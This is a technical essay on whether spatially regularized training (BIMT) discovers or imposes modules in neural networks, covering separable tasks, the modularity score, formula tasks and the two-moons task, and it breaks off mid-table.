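# Separable benchmark tasks and the modules found in spatially regularized neural networks

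## Separable tasks, modular networks and the cost of long connections

A neural network is modular when its units fall into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. Ordinary training rarely produces modular networks, and the networks it does produce are hard for people to understand. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that encourage modularity. One family of methods gives every unit a position in space and penalizes long connections. Networks trained this way often have modules that are easy to see when the network is drawn.

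Many of the tasks in the demonstrations already consist of separate parts, which makes the resulting modules hard to interpret. Suppose a network has four inputs and two outputs, where the first output depends only on the first two inputs and the second output only on the other two. Suppose also that training it with a penalty on long connections produces two modules, one for each half of the task. A diagram of the network would look the same whether the training method can find a task's structure without being given it, or only cuts networks into pieces and this task had an obvious place to cut.

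A task like this one is separable, meaning that its correct answer breaks into parts that can be computed with little or no information from one another. In an entangled task, every useful part of the computation depends on most of the inputs or on the other parts. A module is discovered if it matches a division that exists in the task independently of training, and imposed if the penalty would have produced it even without such a division.

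### A network and its loss

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. Numbers enter at the input layer and move one layer at a time to the output layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, one per connection, and adds up the results and its own constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so before training the connections don't divide the network into modules.

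Vanilla training adjusts the weights and biases only to lower the prediction loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeats the step thousands of times.

The prediction loss depends only on the outputs, so a network with two separate halves scores no better than one that mixes all its inputs in the early layers and separates them later, provided both give the right answers. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that there are also far more ways to mix and separate the inputs than to keep them apart throughout. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to find the modular solution by chance.

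The usual way to simplify a network is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute value of every weight, times a small coefficient, to the loss. This shrinks many weights to nearly zero. The L1 penalty doesn't take distance into account, because an ordinary network doesn't define distances between neurons.

### Brain-inspired modular training

*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which adds distances between neurons to artificial networks. The method is motivated by the fact that connections between distant neurons in a brain use energy and volume and cause delay, whereas shuffling the neurons within a layer of an artificial network changes neither the prediction loss nor the common penalties. Biologists had already proposed connection costs as a reason why brains evolved modules, and had tested the idea on tiny networks with evolutionary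 algorithms. Liu and colleagues applied it to networks trained by gradient descent, aiming to make them easier to interpret.

The first step is to give each neuron coordinates. In the two-dimensional version, the neurons of a layer sit at even spacing along a line of width A, and each layer lies a height h above the previous one. Neuron number j in a layer of n neurons has the horizontal position Aj/n. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two ends plus the height of the gap:

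d = |x − x′| + h

The second step adds the cost of the connections to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ (Σ d·|w| + Σ h·|b|)

The first sum is the length-weighted penalty itself and runs over all connections, each with weight w and length d. The second runs over the biases b, each of which counts as a connection of length h. The coefficient λ sets how much both sums matter relative to getting the answers right. For the formula tasks, Liu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, with λ at 0.001 for the first quarter, 0.01 for the middle half and 0.001 for the last quarter.

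Setting A = 0 puts all the neurons of a layer at the same point. Every connection then has length h, and the penalty becomes a plain L1 penalty. This is useful for experiments because it keeps the pressure towards few connections and removes the pressure towards short ones. With the formula settings, A = 2 and h = 0.1, a connection across the full width is penalized roughly twenty times as much as a vertical one of equal weight (2.1 against 0.1). For the arithmetic tasks the experimenters chose h = 0.5, which lowers the ratio to about five, so the strength of the preference for short connections differs between tasks.

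The third step is swapping neurons. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their incoming and outgoing connections. For each of the top neurons (six for the formulas, thirty for the arithmetic tasks), it finds the swap with another neuron in the same layer that would lower the connection cost the most. If that swap lowers the cost, the two neurons switch positions and take their connections and biases with them.

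A swap changes the network's layout but not the function it computes, because each neuron in the next layer sums its inputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with each pair at horizontal positions 1 and 2. The left input feeds the right hidden neuron, which feeds the left output. The right input feeds the left hidden neuron, which feeds the right output. All four weights equal 1 and h is 0.1, so each connection has length 1.1 and the total cost is 4.4. If the two hidden neurons are swapped, each output still depends on the same input in the same way, but every connection runs straight up and the total cost drops to 0.4.

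Gradient descent would struggle to make this move on its own, because it would have to gradually weaken one route while strengthening another through a neuron that already serves the other output. Halfway through, the two signals would share neurons and the predictions would get worse. Liu and colleagues added swaps because training got stuck at such points, with long connections still in place.

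Researchers usually let input and output neurons swap positions too. An experimenter may list the inputs as x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ when x₁ belongs with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. Swaps can put the partners side by side, so the order of the list neither reveals the grouping nor hinders it.

Earlier work mostly built modules into the architecture by hand, which requires knowing how the problem divides. Liu and colleagues wanted instead to "let modularity emerge from non-modular networks when possible". Researchers still study the hand-built approach. In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) compared architectures that embody different amounts of knowledge about a task, from a dense network with none to a hierarchy of shared modules, and found that reusing modules improved learning efficiency and generalization. BIMT is meant to work without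 such knowledge, but someone still has to choose the space in which the neurons sit, and Liu and colleagues concede that this choice "may require some prior knowledge about the task".

### How a task can come apart

The same paper calls for a "rigorous definition of task modularity", and the field does not have an agreed one. The test tasks for BIMT cover at least four different arrangements:

- Independent outputs: y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³ have no input in common.
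- Shared intermediate features: the three outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² reuse the same squares.
- A chain of steps: y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) needs the sum under the root first and the root afterwards.
- Parallel redundant solutions: for a + b = c, where sums wrap around at 59 as hours do at 12, several groups of neurons can each supply evidence about the same c.

These four cases should look different when the network is drawn. Independent outputs allow two blocks of neurons with no connections between them. Shared features call for a common group of neurons that feeds several parts of the network, and a chain has a bottleneck through which a single number passes. Parallel solutions are unusual because every branch needs both a and b and contributes to the same answer, so the borders between branches don't match any division of the inputs or outputs. Those borders come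 from one way of solving the task, which makes them harder to attribute to the task itself.

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan, Tegmark and colleagues, 2020) defines some of these terms more exactly for use in symbolic regression, the recovery of a formula from a table of data. A function is additively separable if it equals g(some inputs) + h(the remaining inputs), and multiplicatively separable if it equals g(some inputs) × h(the remaining inputs). It is compositional if it equals g(h(x)), with h simpler than the whole function. It has a "generalized symmetry" if some group of inputs affects the output only through a single number computed from that group.

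A generalized symmetry can be detected from the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes. In the chain example, the rates for x₁ and x₂ are (x₁ − x₂)/y and −(x₁ − x₂)/y. Their sizes depend on x₃ and x₄, but they are always equal and opposite. This constant direction means that x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through their difference. Udrescu and colleagues fit an ordinary neural network to the data and run tests like this on the fitted function, without examining the network's connections. Such tests are useful for studying whether modules are discovered or imposed, because researchers can establish how a task divides before adding a penalty.

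*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) instead defines the parts on a graph of logic gates. Two sub-functions are "input separable" if their incoming edges start from non-overlapping sets of nodes, and a sub-function is "reused" if it has two or more outgoing edges. These terms correspond closely to independent outputs and shared features.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which a modular task is a sum of functions that each depend only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning a few weighted combinations of the input values. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)² is modular by this definition because each term depends on a single combination. But both terms use all four inputs, so no division of the input neurons matches the division of the task, and the task is entangled by the stricter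 standard. It would become separable if the two combinations were supplied as inputs, so whether a task is separable depends partly on the variables used to present it.

### Newman's modularity score

Identifying modules in a drawing of a network is a matter of judgement, so Liu and colleagues support their drawings with Q, a score from network science. Q measures how far the number of connections between groups falls below what chance would produce. A low count alone does not show that a network is modular, as Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, because putting every node in a single group leaves no connections between groups.

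Newman and Girvan (2003), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, accordingly defined Q as the share of edges that fall inside groups, minus the share one would expect if the edges fell at random. The documentation for NetworkX's *modularity* function, from the software package that Liu and colleagues used, gives the formula in this form (with an adjustable resolution setting at its usual value of 1):

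Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. m is the number of edges in the graph, L is the number of edges inside the group, and k is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. The weighted version sums edge weights instead of counting edges, so stronger connections count for more.

Take six nodes that form two triangles, with a single edge joining one triangle to the other. There are seven edges, so m = 7. Each triangle has three edges inside it, so L = 3. Two of its nodes have degree 2 and the one at the bridge has degree 3, so k = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², and

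Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14 ≈ 0.357

Splitting the same graph badly, with two nodes from one triangle and the bridge node of the other in one group, gives Q = 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) ≈ −0.214. Putting everything in one group gives 0. If the two triangles are the groups but the bridge's weight is reduced to 0.1, then m = 6.1 and Q rises by a third, to about 0.484, even though every edge is still there. An L1 penalty can raise Q in this way without taking distance into account.

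Newman and Girvan describe a modularity score of 0 as no better than chance and 1 as the maximum, and say that networks with community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. These figures may not apply directly to neural networks.

The highest possible modularity score, Q, depends on the number of groups. With no connections between groups, two equal halves score 0.5 and four equal quarters score 0.75. Layers alone can also produce a positive Q. A fully connected network with four layers of equal width and the same weight on every connection has no modules in any useful sense. But if the first two layers form one group and the last two form another, two thirds of the connections lie inside the groups, against an expected half, which gives Q ≈ 0.167. This happens because the chance baseline allows edges between any two nodes, whereas a feed-forward network only has edges between neighbouring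 layers. Software that searches for a grouping with a high Q can also find a fairly good one in a random graph. Comparing networks of the same shape, trained on the same task in different ways, is therefore much safer than interpreting Q in isolation.

Q also doesn't depend on the positions of the neurons. A swap only relabels the nodes of the graph, so it leaves Q unchanged even if the network looks better when drawn. Swaps can raise Q only indirectly, by changing how the penalty is distributed across connections and therefore which weights shrink in later training.

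A group with a high score counts as a functional module only if someone shows that it does a distinct job. The standard way to show this is ablation, which means switching the group off and seeing which abilities the network loses.

### What the two readings predict

To help tell discovered modules from imposed ones, an experimenter can remove the penalty but keep the separable task, or keep the penalty but switch to an entangled task.

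| Change | If the modules are discovered | If the modules are imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty, keep the separable task | Some sign of the task's division remains, perhaps fainter or only visible in what the neurons do | The modules disappear, and nothing in the network follows their borders |
| Keep the penalty, make the task entangled | The modules disappear, or shrink to whatever divisions the new task still has | About as many modules appear, with borders that match nothing in the task |

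Removing the penalty is the weaker of the two tests, though it seems the more natural one. Patil and colleagues ran a version of it on a logic task in which outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. They trained nine fully connected networks, with one to three hidden layers, in a conventional way, with a mild penalty on squared weights that does little to remove connections. For every path from an input to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along it, then compared paths within each half of the task with paths between the halves. Paths within a half were stronger in the networks with a single hidden layer, but there was no significant difference in the deeper ones. All the networks still got every answer right, so the influence of the wrong inputs must have been cancelling out.

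When the same researchers repeatedly deleted the weakest connections and retrained, for as long as accuracy held up, the two halves separated in the deeper networks as well, even though the pruning used no information about where the network should divide. So a real division in a task can be invisible in the wiring after ordinary training, and pressure towards fewer connections can reveal it. If modules disappear when a penalty is removed, that doesn't prove the penalty imposed them.

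Modules may also exist without being visible in the wiring. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks (those whose activity feeds back into the network over time) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. Networks using tanh, a common nonlinear function, had seemed to have no modules when researchers looked at which task each neuron served. An analysis of combinations of neurons found a clear double dissociation between two of the tasks, with one set of combinations mattering for one task and a different set for the other. Vanilla networks whose wiring shows no clear modules could have a similar structure.

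Changing the task is more informative, and the best illustration I know of the logic uses a different penalty.

 

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, study networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and whose training keeps activity and weights small. The question is whether one neuron should carry two variables or whether two neurons should carry one each. A neuron needs a bias just large enough to keep its activity from going below zero, and bias costs energy. In the simplest case, a mixed neuron with bias b is cheaper than two separate neurons with biases b′ and b″ when

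b² < b′² + b″²

If both variables range from −1 to 1 and the weights are 1, two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If both variables are sometimes −1 together in the data, a mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, and its penalty of 2² = 4 is higher than that of the separate neurons. Under the same penalty formula, if the lowest sum in the data is −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, and its penalty of 1.2² = 1.44 is lower.

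In their linear model, the condition for separation does not depend on how strongly the penalty counts weights relative to activity. Nonlinear networks broadly followed the same pattern. One had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel lay. Its neurons separated the two variables when all combinations occurred and mixed them increasingly as the experimenters removed extreme combinations. The neurons did not separate the variables at all without the constraints, but the task and its data determined whether modules formed with them. Qian and colleagues find a similar dependence on the task using their own penalty. By the definitions above, such modules count as discovered, even though they need a penalty to appear.

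None of this settles the matter for a length-weighted penalty, because a penalty on activity does not depend on where neurons are, whereas a penalty on distance favours connections between neighbours whatever the task. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity rises steadily with the strength of the penalty in networks with a distance cost. One would expect this if the penalty creates modules, but also if a stronger penalty removes more of the connections that obscure an existing division. A rising curve on a single task therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

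The penalty on connection length may not be what produces the modules either. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, find that penalties which make a network sparse promote functional modules without predefined boundaries. The L1 run therefore matters as a third condition alongside vanilla training and BIMT. If modules already appear with an L1 penalty, only any additional modularity can be attributed to penalizing length.

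The prediction loss must be reported with any of these comparisons. If λ is large enough, training will remove connections that an entangled task needs, and the network will split into disconnected parts because it has stopped solving the task.

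## Formulas with independent, shared and composed parts

The simplest test tasks for BIMT are short formulas. Liu and colleagues drew every input at random from the range −1 to 1, calculated the outputs from the formula, and trained fully connected networks on these input-output pairs to minimize mean squared error. The neurons used the SiLU activation function, σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones.

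The three main formulas have independent outputs, shared features and a chain of steps. Their test losses, averaged over five random starting points, were:

| Task | Vanilla | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 |
| Shared features | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 |
| Chain of steps | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 |

All of these errors are small. The BIMT networks leave about half a percent of the output variance unexplained on the first and third tasks, and much less on the second, so they became modular while still fitting the tasks well. But the loss with BIMT was about seven times the loss with vanilla training on the second task and eleven times on the third. On the first task, BIMT did no worse than a plain L1 penalty.

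### Independent outputs

The first task is y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. BIMT produced two separate modules, one connecting x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other connecting x₁ and x₃ to y₂. This division is evident from the formulas, which share no inputs.

The trained networks have so few strong connections that Liu and colleagues could write down how the networks calculate each part of a formula. For example, the networks calculate x² as roughly −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), which gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1. The correct value is 1 in both cases.

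We would also expect this split from the training objective. Suppose a network already predicts y₁ correctly, and a stray connection of weight w adds a signal u from the other half of the task. If u averages zero and is unrelated to y₁, the connection raises the mean squared error by w² times the average of u², and the penalty by λd|w|. Both are lowest at w = 0, so even vanilla training tends to remove a single stray connection.

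Vanilla training leaves in place groups of stray connections whose effects cancel. The simplest example is a network that must copy two independent numbers, u and v, to two outputs through two hidden neurons that only add. The network can give each number its own neuron, which takes four weights of 1. Or one neuron can carry (u + v)/√2 and the other (u − v)/√2, and the outputs can recover u and v by adding and subtracting, which takes eight weights of magnitude about 0.71.

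| | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |

Neither vanilla training nor a penalty on squared weights favors either network. This is consistent with the hidden division in the deeper networks of Patil and colleagues. An L1 penalty is 41% higher for the mixed network and rises steadily from no mixing to equal mixing, so in this example gradient descent can reduce it by gradually separating the two numbers.

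This argument does not depend on distance. On the formula task, a plain L1 penalty alone raised the modularity score from 0.21 to 0.51, and BIMT raised it only a little further, to 0.58.

### When sharing a neuron is cheaper

In the copying example, sharing increases the penalty because a second neuron has to undo the mixing. Under the activity penalty that Dorrell and colleagues study, whether sharing is better also depends on the data, and their theory for linear networks includes a geometric test. For two uncorrelated variables that average zero and range from −1 to 1, each pair of values in the data can be plotted as a point. Separate neurons are optimal if the smallest convex shape around the points encloses a circle of radius 1.

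Independent random draws fill the whole square, which encloses the circle. But if the data had no points near the corners, so that |u| + |v| stayed below 1.4, the circle would stick out slightly and mixed neurons would have a lower penalty. The condition can be very sensitive to individual data points. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point switched the best network from separate to mixed neurons.

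Liu and colleagues drew their inputs independently, so extreme values of different variables could occur together, and their data would favour separation under this objective too. Real measurements often lack such combinations.

The L1 argument also depends on which variables the experimenter supplies. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) trained networks on six independent variables that were mixed together in both the inputs and the outputs. The networks formed a separate sub-network for each variable when their activity could not be negative and training kept activity and weights small. Removing any one of these constraints left the variables mixed, and sparsity constraints did not separate them either.

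A plain L1 penalty has the same limitation, because it separates the variables that the experimenter supplies, which may not be the ones that vary independently. For example, if the inputs are u + v and u − v and the network only has to copy them, the network with the lowest penalty passes each input straight through, so every neuron carries a blend of u and v. In the formula tasks, the supplied variables do vary independently.

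### Shared features and a chain of steps

The second task has the outputs x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². All three outputs need x₁², so a network split into three separate blocks would have to compute it three times. BIMT left three active neurons in one hidden layer, each representing one of the squares, which again matches the obvious reading of the formula.

The result is unsurprising given how many connections each design needs. In the solution that Liu and colleagues extracted, each square uses two neurons in the preceding layer and one in this layer. This shared design needs 12 connections from the preceding layer to the outputs. Forming the sums x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² one layer earlier would need 15, and giving every output its own set of squares would need 18.

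Pressure towards fewer connections separates the outputs in the first task and makes them share neurons in the second. This is evidence that training with the penalty can discover a task's structure. If the penalty simply cut networks into pieces, we would expect separate pieces in the second task too.

The third task is y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two random points in a square. Liu and colleagues write I for the sum under the square root. After training with BIMT, a late hidden layer had only one active neuron, and its activity correlated strongly with I.

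The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a neuron that already carried y would also correlate strongly with I. Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they plotted this neuron's activity against the network's output, and the points closely followed a square-root curve. The network had calculated something like I first and then taken the root.

The formula makes this intermediate step natural but not necessary. The neuron could have carried the square of I, or any other quantity that always rises with I, and later layers could have converted it to y. A scientist who did not know the formula would learn that a single number passes through this point, but would still have to work out which number.

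It is unclear why BIMT lost so much more accuracy than L1 on these two tasks. Long connections may be useful when several outputs share a feature, but the two penalties may also have differed in overall strength. Setting A = 0 gives every connection the minimum length of 0.1, so the L1 penalty does not depend on distance. It is also much weaker unless the experimenter raises λ to compensate.

### Two outputs that both need every input

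A harder demonstration has the outputs

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃

y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

Both outputs depend on all four inputs, so listing the inputs each output uses doesn't reveal any division. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found two parallel modules when they used BIMT to train a network with two hidden layers.

The modules make sense once the outputs are added and subtracted:

(y₁ + y₂)/2 = x₁x₄

(y₁ − y₂)/2 = x₂x₃

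If the network predicted these two combinations instead, the task would have independent outputs. The original task is therefore separable after a change of coordinates, which the network can make in its last layer. It calculates the two products separately, sends both to each output, and reverses the sign of x₂x₃ for y₂.

In this design, both outputs use the same hidden neurons, because calculating each output separately would take four products instead of two. The number of connections into the outputs would stay the same, but everything before them would double.

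The modules match the products in the formulas because mixing inputs from different products takes extra computation. A network can multiply by using squares, since x₁x₄ = ((x₁ + x₄)² − (x₁ − x₄)²)/4. A neuron that squared x₁ + x₂ would produce the term x₁x₂, which neither output contains, so other neurons would have to cancel it.

The same idea is familiar in physics. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, call a system modular if its variables fall into groups that evolve independently, and they train a neural network to find coordinates in which this is true. One example is a pendulum hanging from another pendulum. Each angle affects the other, but for small swings two combinations of the angles oscillate independently, and the method found both. It requires the group sizes in advance, whereas BIMT does not.

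Still, the division in the sum-and-difference task is less hidden than it looks. Each output is already additively separable, and both divide the inputs into the same two groups, x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃.

A tougher test would keep y₁ and replace y₂ with x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Now y₁ pairs x₁ with x₄, while y₂ pairs x₁ with x₂, so no division of the inputs suits both outputs. There is still a hidden division, because

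y₂ + y₁ = (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄)

y₂ − y₁ = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

A network could calculate these two products in separate modules, but each module would need all four inputs. If BIMT found those modules, that would be much better evidence that it can reveal structure people would not notice in the formula.

### Which part of the method produces the modules?

Liu and colleagues used the sum-and-difference task to compare five ways of training. Vanilla training gave a dense network and a lower test loss than BIMT. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. Adding either the distance penalty or swaps to L1 made the network reasonably easy to interpret, although some long connections remained without swaps. Full BIMT gave the simplest network, with two clear modules, and a lower test loss than L1 alone.

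When L1 is combined with swaps but no distance penalty, neither part of the loss depends on where the neurons are, so moving them does not change what gradient descent minimizes. Apart from possible small disturbances to the optimizer, the result should be an ordinary L1 network with its neurons rearranged. If the rearranged network is easier to interpret, then at least some of the structure was already present in the L1 network and the original layout obscured it.

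The distance penalty seems to change the network itself. Liu and colleagues set all weights and biases below a threshold to zero in each trained network, and measured the test loss as they raised the threshold. BIMT and L1 with the distance penalty gave the best trade-offs between parameter count and test loss, and both did better than L1 alone. One plausible reason is that the distance penalty differs between routes that have equal L1 penalties, so training concentrates on fewer of them.

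For this task, sparsity probably accounts for much of the division, while the distance penalty makes the network leaner and swaps make the division easy to see. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one small problem.

### Using the modules on unknown data

The networks received only a table of numbers, with no formula and no information about which inputs belonged together. This is the strongest reason to think they discovered the modules. With the same settings, BIMT produced separate blocks for one formula, shared features for another and a bottleneck for a third. The penalty does not specify that x₁ belongs with x₃, so the borders between the modules must come from the data.

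This could help a scientist who has measurements but no formula. Finding that two of four inputs affect only one of the outputs would let the scientist study the two halves separately. Finding a bottleneck would suggest that several measurements act through a single unknown quantity. Either result would be useful even if no short formula existed.

Ziming Liu calls this goal *structure regression* in a post on his website. Unlike symbolic regression, it tries to recover only the graph of connections. Liu argues that this makes it more robust, much as a material's large-scale behaviour often depends on how its parts interact and little on their details.

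I find this argument convincing about where the borders fall.

 

The experiments are less convincing about whether a scientist should trust a boundary between modules in a new dataset. The experimenters knew the structure of every formula they tested, so the results show that BIMT can find a real division, but not how often it would produce a false one. Liu and colleagues also warn that the connection graphs "can be quite sensitive to random seeds", although the overall structure tends to recur. A scientist would need to train several networks and rely only on the features they have in common.

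### Testing for separability directly

One way to find these divisions without a penalty is to test an ordinary fitted network, as Udrescu and colleagues do. To test for additive separability, they pick two settings for one group of inputs and two for the other, which gives four combinations. If the function is separable, its values at three of the combinations determine the fourth.

The output y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ passes this test because changing both x₁ and x₄ from 0 to 1 raises y₁ by 1, whatever x₂ and x₃ are. The distance formula fails because the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₃ and x₄. If x₂ = 0, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the distance from 0 to 1 when x₃ = x₄, but only from 1 to about 1.41 when x₃ and x₄ differ by 1.

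*KAN 2.0* (2024) describes a similar test based on second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. The paper focuses mainly on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, but the test also works on ordinary networks. If two groups of inputs are additively separable, every second derivative that involves one input from each group is zero. For both outputs of the sum-and-difference task, the only non-zero second derivatives are those that pair x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, and these pairs are the two modules.

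The distance formula needs a more general test because its two halves are added before the root is taken. This test compares the rates at which the output changes with x₁ and x₃. Their ratio is (x₁ − x₂)/(x₃ − x₄), a function of the first pair multiplied by a function of the second, so the test identifies the two halves despite the root. By applying a related test to larger and larger groups of inputs, the software can draw a tree of nested parts.

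Direct tests have worked well on formulas like these. Udrescu and colleagues chose twelve equations with various kinds of modular structure before trying any of them. Their method solved all twelve, while its predecessor solved five. Their larger benchmark includes the distance formula from the BIMT experiments. The method recovered this formula exactly from data with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the output.

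Symbolic regression can also partly succeed, though the case for structure regression implies that it either finds the whole formula or fails. For one equation, the method of Udrescu and colleagues found that the formula was a function of α multiplied by a function of β, but could not identify the complicated function of α. A scientist would still have learned how the problem divides into parts.

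The two approaches tend to make different errors. Udrescu and colleagues argue that a network which overfits noise will usually look less modular than the true function, so their method should miss real divisions more often than it reports false ones. BIMT pushes the network towards fewer and shorter connections, which makes false divisions a more serious concern.

Direct tests can also produce false divisions. In *KAN 2.0*, networks learning sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²) at first appeared to treat all three inputs as separate factors. The test correctly grouped x₂ with x₃ only after more training. An imprecise fit can therefore look more modular than the task is, and too strong a penalty could plausibly have the same effect.

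The results can also depend on the random seed and on the threshold for treating a number as zero. Second derivatives are especially unreliable because training fits only the network's values, not its derivatives. A tiny, rapid ripple in the fitted function barely changes its predictions but can make its second derivatives very large.

A BIMT network can show how several outputs share intermediate steps, whereas direct tests look for particular kinds of structure in one output at a time. But a network's wiring can be hard to read even when the task has a clear structure. *KAN 2.0* applied BIMT's swapping step to a task with nine binary inputs, where the output is the majority of three majority votes, each taken over a separate group of three inputs. The structure was visible in the KAN. In the ordinary network, the first layer showed some signs of it, but the overall division remained unclear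 even after swapping.

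## The two-moons classification task

Anyone can check a module from a formula task against the formula's written terms. The next task in the BIMT experiments has no formula and requires only one decision. The data are points on two interlocking crescents, generated by the Python function *sklearn.datasets.make_moons* from scikit-learn, with optional random noise. Each point has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the network has to tell which crescent it came from.

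The upper crescent is the top half of a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The lower crescent is the bottom half of a circle of the same radius around (1, 0.5), so its left end sits under the arch of the upper one and no straight line separates the two.

The two-moons task has no obvious parts. It has no independent outputs, and neither input alone is enough to classify every point. Without noise, x₂ alone determines the class of about two thirds of the points, because only the upper crescent rises above 0.5 and only the lower one drops below 0. Between those heights, the crescents alternate from left to right (upper, lower, upper, lower), so classifying those points also requires x₁.

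There is still a way to divide the work. The whole upper crescent lies above the curve

x₂ = x₁³ − 1.5x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.75

and the whole lower crescent lies below it. A network could calculate the right-hand side from x₁ alone and then compare the result with x₂. The difference between the two sides is additively separable in the sense that Udrescu and colleagues use.

But the labels fix only the sign of that difference. Multiplying it by 1 + x₁²x₂², which is always positive, gives a score that classifies every point the same way but is not additively separable. The division into two halves is therefore a property of one convenient solution, and neither half is a task in its own right. The independent formulas are easy to divide because they are really two tasks, each with its own correct outputs. Two moons is easy for a different reason, which is its small size.

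### What happened during training

Liu and colleagues chose this task because they expect decision boundaries with fewer pieces to generalize better, and because people can inspect a simple boundary before trusting a classifier. They kept most of the formula settings, with A = 2 and λ = 0.01. The prediction loss was cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

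Vanilla training, an L1 penalty and BIMT all reached 100% accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show whether the penalties made the sparse network's predictions less confident.

The BIMT run had three phases. For the first 1,000 steps, the network mainly learned to fit the data and became only slightly sparser. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, it lost many connections, but hidden neurons still fed both class outputs. After step 3,000, the connections to the class 2 output disappeared, leaving six useful hidden neurons and only the class 1 output receiving useful signals.

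With so few neurons, Liu and colleagues could write the network as a closed formula. The probability of one class is eˢ/(1 + eˢ), where s is a score. The score has two terms. One depends only on x₂, and the network subtracts from it a second term that combines four first-layer neurons:

s = 5.16 × (a term in x₂) − 6.36 × σ(one x₂ neuron and three x₁ neurons, weighted and added)

Every first-layer neuron in the formula takes a single input. Of the three that take x₁, one responds mainly to negative values, one to positive values, and one to values above about 0.9. Together they can bend the boundary at different values of x₁, much as the cubic curve does.

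The exact coefficients are less reliable than this outline. The printed formula contains five different neurons, not six. It also puts (0, 1) and (0, 0.5) in the same class, although they lie on opposite crescents in scikit-learn's coordinates. Unless Liu and colleagues rescaled the data, the printed version is probably missing part of the formula.

They also set each active weight to zero, one at a time, and redrew the boundary. Every deletion caused some misclassifications, so the network had no spare connections.

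This ablation can't identify functional modules here because the network performs only one task. A deletion might damage only the left end of the decision boundary, but that end is part of the same curve rather than a separate task. Any network without redundant weights would also fail after such deletions, whether or not it had modules.

### Why one output lost its connections

The arithmetic of two-class outputs can explain why the final diagram is one-sided. Someone who saw only that diagram might instead conclude that the network had learned to recognize class 1 and treated class 2 as whatever was left over.

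The network produces two output values, z₁ and z₂, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is

e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

The class probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs. Outputs of 3 and 1 give class 1 a probability of about 0.88, and so do outputs of 2 and 0, or 0 and −2. *Softmax regression*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, concludes that one class can have all its weights set to zero without any loss. A network that feeds only the class 1 output can therefore make the same predictions as one that feeds only the class 2 output with every sign reversed.

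Suppose a hidden neuron has to add 4 times its activity to the difference z₁ − z₂. It can do this with a weight of 4 to output 1, a weight of −4 to output 2, or a share to each. With the settings of this run, the two outputs stand 1 apart. If the neuron sits directly below output 1, its two connections have lengths 0.1 and 1.1. The penalties, before multiplying by λ, are:

| Weights to outputs 1 and 2 | L1 penalty | Squared weights | Length-weighted penalty |
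|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 2 and −2 | 4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0 and −4 | 4 | 16 | 4.4 |

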